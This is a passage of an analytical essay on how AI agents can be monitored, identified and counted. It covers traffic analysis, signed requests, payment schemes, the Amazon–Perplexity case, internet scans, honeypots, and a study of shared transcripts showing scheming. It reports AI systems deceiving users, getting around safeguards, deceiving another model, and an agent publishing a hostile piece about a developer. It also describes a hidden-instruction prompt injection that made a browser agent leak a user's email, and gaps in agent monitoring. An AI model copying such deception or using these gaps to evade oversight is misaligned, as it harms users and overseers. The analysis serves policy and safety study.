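Encryption hides the text of a message but not its size or timing, so it is a smaller obstacle to monitoring than it might seem. *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (2026) tested whether an observer could tell which task a group of agents was working on from their encrypted traffic with a model. The classifier achieved about 85% balanced accuracy, and 54–59% without any information about message size, compared with 10% for random guessing. Confidential computing would not by itself remove these patterns in size and timing. However, the classifier only had to choose from a short list of known tasks, and an observer on the open internet would face many tasks that were not on the list.

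The observer also needs access to the traffic. Bollinger and colleagues say that outsiders can monitor the detection point without privileged access. But they also compare the work to signals intelligence and note that cloud companies and API vendors are the ones that can see the relevant traces. An employer has some access to its own network. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) describes a rule that raises an alert when a program looks up a model company's address and then opens a command line. But a monitor on an employee's computer would miss agents that run inside virtual machines or entirely in the cloud.

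Ordinary agents also contact model companies all day, so anyone who sees the traffic still has to decide which of it is suspicious. Even OpenAI did not connect its own agents to the attack on Hugging Face until a week after the attack ended. Monitoring this traffic is therefore most useful for hosted models whose providers look for problems or cooperate with an investigator. It is a poor way to find agents that people run themselves, especially those that use local models.

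### Surveillance by cloud companies

Better monitoring would also create risks. Chan and colleagues point out that a handful of companies dominate the cloud market, so monitoring their customers would amount to monitoring much of society. Providers could infer sensitive information about users and abuse it, governments could demand it, and attackers could steal it from providers with poor security.

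A promise not to read prompts doesn't fully protect users' privacy. In *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025), researchers used encrypted traffic to identify which agents a person was using, then combined this information over time to infer private facts about them. For example, someone who regularly uses an agent for managing diabetes probably has diabetes or cares for someone who does. A compute provider that kept detailed traffic records to find dangerous agents could learn similar facts about harmless users.

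Chan and colleagues suggest limiting how many records an outside party can see and how detailed they are. A regulator wanting to know how common large agent deployments are could receive totals without names. If it were investigating a particular fraud, it could request one account's records, and an independent adjudicator could decide whether the need was compelling enough. Routine access to names would be allowed only for high-risk or high-volume activity. The US derivatives regulator already collects identifying information on traders above a certain size to add up their positions across brokers.

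Another possibility is a decentralised custody scheme, in which users or their accountable representatives, rather than the provider, would decide who could use the provider's logs. Chan and colleagues also want more openness about what providers collect and what governments request from them. Heim and colleagues would have providers give regulators general figures on computing use on request, but keep detailed records confidential unless an enforcement action or court case required them.

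These limits are easier to maintain if oversight covers only a few very large customers, as Egan and Heim intended. A threshold low enough to include one server with 200 agents would also include a hospital that rents a server to run its own model to avoid sending patients' records to an AI company. The hospital would then have to explain to its cloud provider how it uses the model.

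## What websites, payment firms and other services can see and require

An agent that uses a local model may leave no records with a cloud company, but it still has to contact an airline to book a flight. Websites, banks and other service providers receive such requests no matter who runs the agent, which is why GitHub has records of MJ Rathbun's activity. These providers can also refuse requests, so they can set conditions for operators whom no deployer supervises.

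### What each service sees

Chan and colleagues point out that a service provider sees only the outputs relevant to its own service. Suppose a fraudster's agent registers a web address, copies photographs from a genuine furniture shop's website, buys advertisements and opens an account with a payment firm. The registrar sees a small purchase, the furniture shop sees a visitor to its website, and the advertising company and payment firm each see a new customer. None of them sees the instruction to set up a fake shop, and the activity each one sees is common among honest businesses.

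Some companies see more because they handle payments or traffic for many services. A card network could notice that one card had paid for 40 web addresses in a day. A content delivery network, such as Cloudflare, passes traffic to websites on their owners' behalf and can compare requests to thousands of sites. Even these companies see only part of an agent's activity. The card network usually learns the merchant and the amount but not what the customer bought, and neither company receives the agent's prompt.

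Services that require a login often know a lot about the user. If an agent shops through a customer's Amazon account, Amazon has the customer's name, address and card details, but it may not know whether the customer or a program placed the order. A GitHub account, by contrast, may be traceable only to an email address.

### Access in exchange for an identifier

Chan and colleagues propose that services require an identifier or another visibility measure for access, which would give operators a reason to label their agents. A bank could accept only agents with identifiers from deployers it trusted, and the identifier could confirm that the agent had permission to make payments. Each service would enforce the requirement on its own visitors, so no central authority would have to find every agent.

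Many services also offer an API. An agent can usually work faster and more reliably through an API than through a website, so Chan and colleagues expect some operators to accept the service's conditions for using it. The service can then limit how often an agent sends requests or which functions it can use.

However, a service may use an identifier to keep agents out. Modern Retail's *The Amazon Effect* (2025) describes a rule Amazon used to block "ChatGPT-User", the agent that ChatGPT uses to fetch live information. The agent was easy to block because OpenAI had given it a recognisable name. An operator who expects their agent to be blocked is better off leaving it unlabelled. Chan and colleagues' proposal therefore works only if services admit at least some labelled agents and can recognise many unlabelled ones.

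### How a signed request works

Browsers already send websites a label called the user-agent string, but it is poor evidence of what software is making the request, because any program can copy Chrome's string exactly. Educated Guesswork's *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity*, a blog post by a former Mozilla employee, points out that Chrome's string also contains the names "Mozilla", "AppleWebKit" and "Safari". Browser makers write strings this way because some websites disable features for browsers they do not recognise.

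Web Bot Auth replaces this unverified label with a cryptographic signature. Cloudflare promoted the scheme in 2025, and the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body, set up a working group on it. OpenAI was early to use it for its ChatGPT agent. Suppose a small company with the web address tripagent.example runs a booking agent and wants an airline to recognise the agent.

1. **Key creation.** The company's software generates a private key and a matching public key. The private key can produce signatures, while the public key can only check them. The company keeps the private key secret.
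2. **Publication.** The company puts the public key in a file at a standard location on tripagent.example. Anyone who downloads the file over an encrypted connection can be fairly confident that it came from whoever controls that address.
3. **Signed request.** When the agent searches for a flight, its software adds three headers to the request. One gives the company's web address. Another lists the parts of the request that the signature covers, the times when the signature was made and expires, and the key that made it. The third contains the signature.
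4. **Verification.** The airline, or a content delivery network working for it, obtains the public key and uses it to check the signature. The check fails if someone has changed a covered part of the request or used a different private key. The airline also rejects a signature that has expired.
5. **Decision.** The airline applies its own rules for tripagent.example. It might allow searches but not bookings, limit the agent to ten requests a minute, or refuse it altogether.

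A valid signature shows that the sender had access to the private key matching a public key on tripagent.example, and that the parts of the request it covers have not been changed since it was signed. In the basic version, those parts include the airline's web address but not necessarily the flight or the passenger's name, so someone who intercepted the headers might be able to attach them to a different request to the same airline. A short expiry time and a number that works only once make this harder.

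The signature does not reveal who the user is, what they asked for or which model the agent uses. If tripagent.example signs every customer's requests with one key, the airline cannot tell the customers apart by their signatures. A valid signature also does not show that the company is honest or that the agent is following its instructions. A fraudster can register a web address and sign requests correctly. A missing signature is not evidence that the visitor is human, since plenty of software does not use the scheme.

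An operator without a deployer can follow the same five steps with a personal web address, and the mathematics works equally well. But the airline won't recognise the address when it decides how to treat the request. Developers of agent software cannot solve this by putting the same private key in every copy of their program, because anyone could extract it and impersonate all the other users. Each operator needs a separate key, or a company has to sign requests for them, which reintroduces an intermediary.

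An operator that uses the same key with an airline, a pharmacy and a newspaper loses some privacy, because those services can compare records and link the visits. Using a new key for each service prevents this, but the operator then can't carry a reputation from one service to another.

### Identifiers that say more about the agent

An airline that knows an agent's web address may still want to know whom to call if the agent makes 500 bookings by mistake. *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), another paper led by Chan, proposes identifiers for particular instances of AI systems, down to a single chat session. Investigators may need information about both an individual aircraft and its model, such as the Boeing 747. Similarly, an agent's identifier could help people find safety certificates for the underlying system, past incidents involving that instance and somebody who can shut it down. The paper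 considers identifiers most worthwhile for AI systems that can have a large effect, such as those that make financial transactions or contact people.

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2025) places identifiers within a larger set of tools. Identity binding, for example, links an agent to a person or company that can take legal responsibility for it. Certification supports claims about an agent's properties or behaviour. The paper also suggests separate channels for agent traffic, so that a service could stop malfunctioning agents without shutting out its human customers. With rollbacks, a service could undo some of what an agent had done, so the airline could cancel the 500 bookings even if nobody had found the operator.

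These additions require somebody to check the information. If a home operator claims that an agent never spends more than €100, for example, somebody has to inspect the software and get some assurance that the operator will not change it afterwards. A large deployer could pay for such an inspection once and spread the cost over all its customers.

In early 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative, and its cybersecurity centre published a concept paper on how organisations could identify agents, control what they may do and record their actions. The paper concentrates on agents that organisations use internally, where an employer can issue and withdraw credentials. This approach would help a hospital find out which of its agents opened a patient's file. An airline that receives a request from a stranger's agent has a harder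 problem, because it has no authority over the operator and no earlier record of the agent.

### Payment schemes and public registries

Payment firms are well placed to deal with unfamiliar agents, because merchants already rely on them to decide whether a stranger's card is good. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, introduced in October 2025, uses signed requests much like those in Web Bot Auth to let merchants check whether an agent belongs to Visa's programme and intends to shop. Mastercard's Agent Pay, also from 2025, gives an approved agent a token that replaces the card number. The token works only for that agent and within limits the customer has agreed to.

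These schemes are more informative than a signature from an unknown web address because a bank has usually verified the cardholder's identity. But they are useful mainly at the checkout, and an agent that copies photographs or publishes an attack on somebody's reputation may never make a payment.

Other payment systems require less information. With x402, a server can respond to a request with a price, and the agent's software can pay automatically, often in digital dollars. Payment can be enough to get access, so the service may learn only the address that sent the money. *Governance by Design* (Ruan, 2026) lists Coinbase, Cloudflare, Google, Visa and Stripe among the protocol's backers.

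ERC-8004 is a proposed standard for public registries of agents on Ethereum, a large blockchain network. Its identity registry gives each agent a numbered entry that points to a file with the agent's name, description and contact points. A second registry stores feedback from people or agents that have dealt with it, and a third stores the results of outside checks. The registries have been running on Ethereum's main network since January 2026. An operator can register without a deployer's permission, which suits decentralised deployment, but nobody has to verify the operator's name. An operator with a bad reputation can start again under a new entry, and an operator with many entries can use them to leave good feedback for its own agent.

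The number of entries in an agent registry is a poor measure of how many agents use it. Moltbook, the social network for agents, had more than 770,000 registered agents, but Ruan cites research that found only about 90,700, or 12%, active during the study period. Ruan also puts OpenClaw's monthly active users at more than 2 million as of March 2026, so an identification scheme for self-run agents would have to reach many people before a website could reasonably treat a missing identifier as suspicious.

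Ruan looked in the ecosystem around OpenClaw for 64 functions that a well-governed society of agents might need, and found public evidence for at most 19% of them. The list comes from the sociologist Talcott Parsons' theory of how societies hold together, and another researcher might have chosen quite different functions. Ruan also found the same pattern in ERC-8004, x402 and other agent protocols. Their developers had built technical tools, such as registries that can store complaints, but little of the active governance needed to investigate them.

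| Scheme | Who vouches for the agent | What a service learns | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web Bot Auth | The holder of a web address | Which address signed the request | The user, the goal and whether the signer is trustworthy |
| Card-network schemes | The card network, with the customer's bank behind the payment | That the agent belongs to the programme and can pay | What the agent does elsewhere |
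| x402 | Nobody | That a payment has arrived | Usually, who paid |
| ERC-8004 | Nobody at registration; others can add feedback later | The agent's public entry and its history | The operator's identity, unless the operator proves it |

### Agents that use an ordinary browser

All these schemes share the weakness that an agent can use a website through its ordinary pages. Educated Guesswork describes a browser with a built-in agent, in which the browser's engine communicates with the website as usual while agent software reads the page and controls what the engine clicks and types. If the agent shares the user's cookies, the small files that keep people logged in, the website receives requests from the user's own browser and account. The website does not have to offer an API or agree to the agent's access.

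The website can still look for signs that software is in control. In *FP-Inconsistent* (2024), Venugopalan, Munir and colleagues built a website and tested two anti-bot services on about half a million visits from 20 sellers of automated traffic. On average, one service missed 53% of the visits and the other 45%. The sellers advertised their traffic as undetectable, so an agent whose developer makes no effort to hide it may be easier to recognise. But the study tested commercial bot traffic rather than today's AI agents, which can respond more flexibly to what is on a page.

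False alarms also limit how many agents a shop can block. Suppose a shop has 1,000,000 visits a day, 20,000 of them from agents, and a detector that catches 90% of agent visits and wrongly flags 1% of human ones. Blocking every flagged visit would stop 18,000 agent visits and 9,800 human visits. Few shops would turn away that many customers, so a shop would probably set the detector to flag fewer visits, which would let more agents through.

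Chan and colleagues suggest new tests similar to CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to tell people from programs, but warn that these tests must keep working as agents improve. Existing CAPTCHAs already worked poorly in 2023. In *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs*, Searles, Nakatsuka and colleagues compared people's results with published results for programs that solve CAPTCHAs. The programs were right 85–100% of the time, and people 50–85%. A harder puzzle may therefore exclude more people than programs.

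For high-risk actions, a service could ask for proof of a person's identity, as banks do when somebody opens an account. Chan and colleagues note that agents might forge documents or use stolen ones. More simply, a genuine customer can pass the check and then hand the session to an agent.

Websites can nevertheless catch some agents that don't identify themselves. In September 2026, Amazon began blocking Muse, Meta's AI assistant. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that people who had sent Muse to shop saw a notice about an "unauthorized AI agent". Amazon also complained that Muse did not identify itself while browsing, so Amazon evidently had another way to recognise at least some of the visits. It can compare visits from Muse's many users, but has far less data on an agent that one person has assembled at home. Amazon has not published how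 many agents it misses.

### Amazon's case against Perplexity

Amazon has also gone to court over an agent that did not identify itself. Perplexity, an AI company, released a browser called Comet in 2025 with an optional agent, the Assistant. Before the release, Amazon had told Perplexity's chief executive that Perplexity's AI products could not use the Amazon store. Amazon sued in November 2025.

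According to the appeal court's opinion in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (Smith, 2026), when a customer asks Perplexity's Assistant to find a product, the Assistant takes screenshots of the browser on the customer's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers. The servers send back instructions for navigating the store. Perplexity therefore receives the customer's request and pictures of Amazon's pages, but Amazon exchanges data only with the customer's browser and sees what looks like a customer shopping.

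The dispute centred on Perplexity's decision not to use a user-agent string that would reveal the Assistant and let Amazon block it. In its complaint, which Educated Guesswork quotes, Amazon accused Perplexity of falsely labelling the Assistant's activity as coming from Chrome. Amazon was able to identify and block the Assistant at first, but the companies disagree about whether Perplexity then knowingly changed the string.

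Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. On 9 March 2026 the trial judge issued a preliminary injunction barring the agent from Amazon's store. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeal court for the western United States, suspended the order during the appeal and overturned it on 4 August. The Indian Express article *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools* calls the decision the first by a federal appeal court on whether agents acting for users can legally access online platforms.

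The decision depended on who "accesses" Amazon's computers. The court concluded that the customer does, using the Assistant as a tool, because Perplexity's own servers never communicate directly with Amazon's. It also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could make ordinary customers criminals for helping Perplexity gain access.

Smith confined the ruling to these two laws and the facts before the court. An AI company with more control over its agent might count as accessing a website itself. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), a law firm's summary, adds that agents face more legal risk if they do not go through the user's computer. Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service.

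Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider the ruling (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). The court left it in place on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Constantin reports that the amended complaint Amazon filed later that month relied on contract law and accused Perplexity of making a claim to the appeal court that its own servers contradicted.

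At a hearing on 20 November, the trial judge indicated that at least one of Amazon's claims, about actions by Perplexity's employees, might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). By 1 December the judge had dismissed part of the amended suit but allowed claims about the Assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*). Amazon can continue its case, but it has no court order keeping the Assistant out of its store.

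The August ruling probably makes anti-hacking law even less useful against the developer of a fully local agent. Perplexity receives screenshots and sends instructions, but a developer whose model runs on the customer's computer does neither. A website could still enforce its terms against the customer by closing the account, if it can tell that an agent used it.

### Why a website might want to know

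Amazon argues that agents put its customers at risk, and the risk is real. Educated Guesswork describes a demonstration by Brave, a rival browser maker, in which hidden instructions on a Reddit page caused Comet to hand over a user's email. Instructions hidden in a product photograph might similarly make an agent buy the wrong goods or write fake reviews. A shop that knew an agent was present could ask the customer to confirm unusual purchases.

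The appeal court found Amazon's evidence weak, since only one of the security risks the company's expert described involved a shopping website, and that website was not Amazon. Educated Guesswork also argues that security alone is unlikely to explain the lawsuit, because ordinary browsers have serious flaws too and card fraud is already common.

Amazon also has commercial reasons to keep agents out. It sells prominent places in its search results, which an agent can ignore, and it launched its own agents in 2025. Perplexity, which has its own interest in the dispute, said that AI agents "don't have eyeballs to see the pervasive advertising". These commercial motives matter for visibility because a website can use an agent's identifier to exclude a competitor as well as to protect customers. Amazon's spokesperson defended its position by comparing shopping agents to food delivery apps, which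 she said should respect a restaurant's decision about whether to take part.

### Would access rules favour a few companies?

If enough useful services demanded identifiers from certified deployers, people would have to use those deployers' agents. Chan and colleagues raise this objection to their own proposal. The certified deployers might keep excessive logs because a government demanded them, or gain influence over the rules and use it to exclude competitors. Their agents might also serve some people badly, such as users who need a language that few companies support. And if most people relied on three or four deployers, a failure at one could affect much of the economy.

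The objection is even stronger for those who run their own agents. Someone who runs a local model to keep medical records private might have to give those records to an approved deployer to book a doctor's appointment. The deployer would receive the whole conversation in order to supply the website with a label.

Chan and colleagues suggest free certification, modelled on Let's Encrypt. Web Bot Auth already makes part of this possible, because anyone with a web address can publish a key. But Let's Encrypt succeeded partly because browsers accept its free certificates just as they accept paid ones. Nothing similar requires a bank to treat a home operator's certificate like OpenAI's, so even with free certification, each service could still admit only the operators it recognises.

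Another reply is to require identifiers only where the possible harm is serious. Chan and colleagues cite scientific platforms that handle pathogens or dangerous chemicals. They also suggest prioritising business uses over personal ones, perhaps with a duty only for companies above a certain size. A person could then run a private agent to compare train times without registering it, while a laboratory supplier could insist on knowing who was ordering. This would keep legal requirements narrow, but private companies could still set broader ones, just as Amazon blocked Muse without being legally required to.

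Some services need to know only that a real person is behind an account, so a proof of personhood could replace a name. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues describe such a system in *Personhood credentials* (2024). An issuer, such as a government office, checks that an applicant is a real person who has not already received a credential. The person's device can later prove to a website that it holds a valid credential without revealing which one. The website can recognise a credential it has seen before and so limit each person to one account, but two websites cannot use the proofs to link a person's visits.

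A credential of this kind cannot show that a person is at the keyboard, because its holder can let an agent use it. It can make mass deception harder, since someone with one credential could not open 10,000 accounts on a service that allows one per person. It also leaves operators free to choose their own model and software. Issuers would have the power to exclude people, so Adler and colleagues want several of them. Someone wrongly refused by one issuer could try another, although issuers that did not coordinate might give the same person several credentials.

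## Counting and observing agents from outside

A website can count only the agents that visit it and that it recognises. Nobody has a count of all agents, or of the share that run outside a deployer's view. In 2024, Chan and colleagues expected deployers to handle a substantial share of agents, but they based this on deployers' control of the best models, not on a measurement.

### Does a good agent still require a deployer?

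Casper and colleagues estimate that open-weight models are 6 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, citing work from 2024 and 2025. The estimate is getting old, and the gap can be larger in some fields than in others. But even a constant lag matters less over time for any particular task. If hosted models could first run a convincing invoice fraud in January, open-weight models should be able to do it by the following January, and the fraudster may gain little from newer models. Only tasks near the limit of what any model can do would still require a deployer.

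Hardware may limit operators more than the lag does. Bollinger and colleagues interviewed a cybersecurity director who said that a system close to the frontier needs at least 8 to 16 graphics chips, and some designs 72 or more. A software engineer told them that models on consumer hardware costing under $5,000 are "really not that smart". The engineer also expected rising prices to push more people towards cloud companies, and claimed that the cost of memory had tripled between 2024 and early 2026. Both interviewees were anonymous, and these are their opinions. A weak model may also be good enough to book a flight, and NVIDIA recommends several such models for running agents on gaming cards.

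To estimate how much agent activity deployers can't see, researchers would need to know where each agent's model runs, which public counts of agents don't record. Even a reliable figure for the open-weight share of all model use would not be enough, because many people use open-weight models through hosting companies, which receive their prompts.

### How an internet scan finds agents

OpenClaw waits for connections on port 18789, a numbered channel on the computer where it runs. By default, only programs on the same computer can connect. In *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*, a report by the security company Bitsight, Cruz explains that many operators want to reach their agent from a phone, so they rent a cheap server and open the port to the whole internet. The software shows a security warning, and some people switch off the protection to make the warning go away.

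Anyone can then find the agent with a scanner that tries port 18789 on every public internet address. If a machine answers, the scanner requests a web page and compares the reply with known features of OpenClaw, such as the page title. Bitsight could scan the entire internet in a few hours, so it repeated the scan every day.

The published results differ enormously.

| Who counted | When (2026) | What they counted | Result |
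|---|---|---|---|
| Censys | 31 January | Pages with either of the software's two earlier names in the title | 21,639 |
| Bitsight | 27 January to 8 February | Distinct instances, added up over daily scans | Over 30,000 |
| SecurityScorecard | February | Exposed instances | 40,214, later 135,000 |
| Flare | February | Machines with port 18789 open | Over 312,000 |
| Cato Networks executive | 24 March | Unknown; a live search of Censys | Almost 500,000 |
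| CyberDesserts | 31 March | Machines that Censys had identified as running OpenClaw | 63,070 |

Some of the variation is real growth. Censys maintains a searchable index of machines on the internet, and its *OpenClaw in the Wild* reports a rise from about 1,000 instances to over 21,000 in less than a week. Censys probably missed a few because its query listed the titles "Moltbot Control" and "clawdbot Control". The project had become OpenClaw the day before, and Bitsight had already found instances with the new name.

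The number of agents reported also depends on the unit counted. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances*, SecurityScorecard found 40,214 instances on 28,663 internet addresses. Counting addresses instead would have given a total 29% lower.

### Where the 30,000 and 500,000 figures came from

*ASTELD* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026), a paper on classifying agent software, reports that late-March checks found about 500,000 internet-facing instances and that more than 30,000 exposed instances had material security risks. Both figures are taken from press and company reports, and they appear to come from separate scans six weeks apart. Because the paper presents them as if they described the same moment, a reader could reasonably conclude that about 6% of exposed agents were risky, which the figures may not support.

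The smaller number matches Bitsight's count, which ended on 8 February. Bitsight counted every exposed instance it found, without testing for particular risks. The count is also a running total, so an agent that was online for one afternoon in January counts as much as one that ran throughout. Fewer than 30,000 may have been online on any single day.

The larger number comes from an interview at a security conference, during which Etay Maor of Cato Networks searched Censys, according to Claw Times' retelling of a VentureBeat article. Maor said he had seen 230,000 instances the week before and now found "almost half a million". nextcoreenews (2026), which reposted the article, dates the search to 24 March. Neither account gives the query he used.

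A week later, the small security blog CyberDesserts also searched Censys and found about an eighth as many exposed agents. Its post, *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (2026), includes the query, which was limited to machines that Censys had identified as running OpenClaw and had checked within the previous day or so. It is unlikely that almost 90% of exposed agents disappeared in seven days, so Maor probably used a broader search.

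Flare's *Widespread OpenClaw Exploitation by Multiple Threat Groups* describes a search for port 18789 alone on Shodan, a rival of Censys. The search returned over 312,000 machines in February. Other programs can also use that port, and some machines answer on every port, so an open port is weak evidence of an agent. CyberDesserts notes that a Shodan search for machines that name OpenClaw in their reply finds far fewer than Censys does, and that counts from two methods can differ by a factor of 1,000 on the same day.

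CyberDesserts' figure is the most credible for late March, because anyone with access to Censys could have repeated the search. Its claim that exposure had fallen by 53% since February is weaker, because the earlier figure of 135,000 came from SecurityScorecard and part of the fall may reflect differences between the two companies' methods.

### Agents that a scan cannot reach

All these counts miss agents whose operators follow OpenClaw's security advice. Such an agent may accept connections only from its own computer, or its operator may reach it through an encrypted tunnel. Censys says many operators reportedly use Cloudflare's tunnels, but that nobody has published authoritative figures. Scanners therefore find mostly the agents of careless or inexperienced people. CyberDesserts says of the falling totals that an agent drops out of the count when its operator closes the port, but still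 runs with the same permissions.

A rough comparison suggests how much scans miss. Ruan put OpenClaw's monthly active users at more than 2 million in March, and the 63,070 exposed instances would be about 3% of that. But the user figures are doubtful. Li and colleagues give more than 3 million for late April, relying partly on web pages that compile statistics from elsewhere. It is unclear how anyone counted users, because OpenClaw has no central server that they all connect to. The OpenClaw Foundation's daily update checks would probably give a better count than any scan, though they would miss operators who turn the checks off.

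Combining several scans would not solve the problem. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking the fish from one catch and counting how many of them turn up in a second. If one scan found 20,000 agents, another found 30,000, and 15,000 were in both, the same method would give 20,000 × 30,000 / 15,000 = 40,000 agents. But the method assumes that every agent has some chance of appearing in each scan. An agent behind a home router has none, so the method would estimate only the number of exposed agents.

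Scans are also poor evidence of where operators live, because they locate the server, which the operator may have rented from another country. In January, Censys found the largest number of instances in the United States, but in CyberDesserts' later count, about half were on the servers of three Chinese cloud companies, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu. Cruz found that a widely shared map of OpenClaw instances actually showed terrorist attacks between 1970 and 2015.

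A scan of control pages also cannot show which model an agent uses. An exposed OpenClaw instance might send every prompt to OpenAI, or it might run a model locally and send none to an outside provider. Even a complete count of these pages would therefore not show what share of agent activity deployers cannot see.

### Downloads and skill registries

Public download counts include software that people run in private, which scans miss. Bollinger and colleagues cite a study of 8,608 Hugging Face repositories that held open-weight models with altered safety behaviour, which users had downloaded 43.1 million times. In tests, the altered models complied with 80% of unsafe prompts, compared with 19.2% for the originals. The downloads show that there is demand for models without safeguards, but not how many agents are running, because one downloaded copy may run on 50 machines or on none.

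Counting skills comes closer to measuring actual use of agents. A skill is a set of written instructions that tells an agent how to do a task such as managing a calendar, and OpenClaw users share them through a public registry called ClawHub. Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *After the Party*, found that ClawHub's listings rose from 33,399 to 65,175 in 91 days between March and June. The number of new listings peaked in March, however, and had fallen to a fraction of that by May.

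These totals measure what people publish. An author can upload 100 skills that nobody uses, and a single popular skill may run on thousands of machines. The top tenth of skills received 47% of all downloads, while 78% of listings had neither a star nor a comment. Xiong and Zhang treat downloads as a measure of attention rather than active use. They excluded the registry's installation counts from part of their analysis because those counts are too low.

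Researchers also depend on what the registry publishes. During the study, ClawHub's public edit history and the text of its comments became unavailable. Xiong and Zhang had to reconstruct the March total because their later crawl had overwritten most of the earlier records. Anyone tracking such a registry over several years would have to keep dated copies.

### Moltbook's 1.5 million agents

The number of accounts on a social network for agents can be an unreliable count of the agents themselves. *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) reports that Moltbook opened on 28 January 2026 and claimed 1.5 million registered agents within 72 hours. Researchers at the security company Wiz then found that about 17,000 people controlled these accounts, an average of 88 each. The site did not limit registrations, and one researcher showed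 that a single agent could create hundreds of thousands of accounts.

Far fewer accounts posted than registered. Weidener and colleagues describe a dataset of 39,026 posts by 14,490 agents, about 1% of those registered. The dataset may be incomplete, so the true share could be higher. Ruan cites research that put the active share at 12%, but of only about half as many registered agents.

Shambaugh cited the Tsinghua estimate that people posing as bots produced 54% of the activity. That estimate covers posts and comments, not accounts, so it cannot be used to work out how many of the 1.5 million are genuine agents. On a site with 10,000 quiet agents, a few dozen busy people could write more than half of the posts.

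It is also hard to tell whether a person or an agent wrote a post. Posting times may not help. Moltbook schedules each agent to visit roughly every four hours, but one of the studies that Weidener and colleagues review found no reliable four-hour pattern. Many posts may involve both a person and an agent, because an owner can tell an agent what to write about and leave the wording to it. Shambaugh faced the same uncertainty about a single post, even though he knew far more about its circumstances.

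Moltbook is still useful for studying how agents behave in public. Researchers have used it to examine toxic posts, attempted prompt injections and how agents respond to risky instructions. But its agents are a poor sample of all agents, because the site attracts people who want to show their agents off, and a firm has no reason to put its invoicing agent there.

### Decoy servers

Security researchers set up decoy servers, called honeypots, that imitate vulnerable systems and record whoever tries to break in. Ordinary users have no reason to visit one, so researchers have few innocent visitors to filter out.

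Cruz quotes a team that put a decoy imitating OpenClaw on port 18789 and saw the first probes within minutes. Some visitors tried to manipulate the AI with hidden instructions. The more skilled ones ignored the AI and sent commands straight to the Gateway, using functions from OpenClaw's code. A writer for the SANS Internet Storm Center, which collects reports of internet attacks, recorded only 52 requests that mentioned OpenClaw or other AI products between 10 March and 13 April 2026, or one or two a day.

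CyberDesserts reports that the monitoring company GreyNoise saw 9,993 internet addresses probing port 18789 on 31 March and classified 3,282 of them as malicious. CyberDesserts warns that the probes may have been aimed at other software that also uses the port.

All these figures count people or programs that search for agents, and are weak evidence of how many agents exist. A decoy could also catch agents that carry out attacks, but its owner would have to distinguish them from ordinary scripts. The owner could put an instruction in the server's reply, such as a request to answer a simple riddle. A conventional script would ignore it, while a program that passes the text to a language model might respond. A cautious agent could also ignore it, so this test would give a minimum count. It would also miss agents that attack a chosen target, as OpenAI's did with Hugging Face, and agents that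 cause harm without breaking into anything.

### Publicly shared transcripts

People often publish their conversations with AI systems, especially when something strange happens. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, runs the Loss of Control Observatory, which collects these transcripts and looks for signs of scheming, in which an AI system pursues a hidden goal while avoiding human oversight. According to a summary by Bollinger and colleagues, the Observatory identified 698 credible incidents related to scheming in more than 183,000 transcripts that users shared between October 2025 and March 2026. There were 4.9 times as many incidents in the last month as in the first, a statistically significant rise.

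The incidents include systems that disregarded instructions, got around safeguards or deceived their users. One AI model kept up a deception for months, and another evaded a restriction by deceiving a second model. A third case, in which an agent "autonomously" published a hostile piece about a developer who had rejected its code, is evidently the attack on Shambaugh. He put the chance that the agent acted without direction at 75%, so at least this incident is less certain than its description suggests. Bollinger and colleagues say that the incidents are anomalies in what AI systems wrote, not evidence of AI operating autonomously in the wild.

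The method has an advantage for decentralised deployment because it doesn't need the deployer's cooperation. If the operator of a home agent publishes a log, anyone can read it. Bollinger and colleagues rate this source highly for both feasibility and value, but their rating is not fully independent, because their expert adviser, Tommy Shaffer Shane, was also lead author on the Observatory's study.

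Dividing 698 by 183,000 gives 0.38%, or about one transcript in 262. This is not the rate at which AI systems scheme, because people choose which transcripts to publish. Let p be the true share of conversations that contain an incident, and let s be how many times more likely people are to share those conversations than ordinary ones. The share of published transcripts with an incident is then

f = ps / (ps + 1 − p).

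If people share both kinds of conversation equally often, s is 1 and the true rate is also one in 262. But a conversation in which an AI lies to its user is more interesting than one about a recipe. If people are 100 times more likely to share it, the true rate is about one in 26,000. The bias could also run the other way, because a company whose agent deceived a customer may want to keep the log private. If incidents were only a tenth as likely to appear as other conversations, the true rate would be about one in 27. The Observatory's data are not enough to determine s.

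The formula also depends on readers recognising the incident in a published transcript. A user who believes an agent's false report has no special reason to share the transcript, and an analyst may be unable to tell from the text that the report was false. An agent that works overnight may produce a log that nobody reads. The Observatory's transcripts record chatbot conversations, so they may be a poor guide to agents that mostly send requests to tools.

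The 4.9-fold rise is hard to interpret for similar reasons. The monthly number of published incidents depends on how much people use AI, how often that use leads to incidents and how readily users publish them. If each of these increased by 70%, the total would rise about 4.9-fold (1.7 × 1.7 × 1.7). The rise is statistically significant, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, but the significance test does not separate these causes. OpenClaw became popular in the middle of the period, which probably increased both the number of agents and public interest in their misbehaviour.

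The transcripts are better evidence that certain behaviour happens at all. Even if half of the 698 cases were mistaken or staged, there would still be hundreds of examples from systems in ordinary use rather than laboratory tests.

### Four types of deployment, seen from outside

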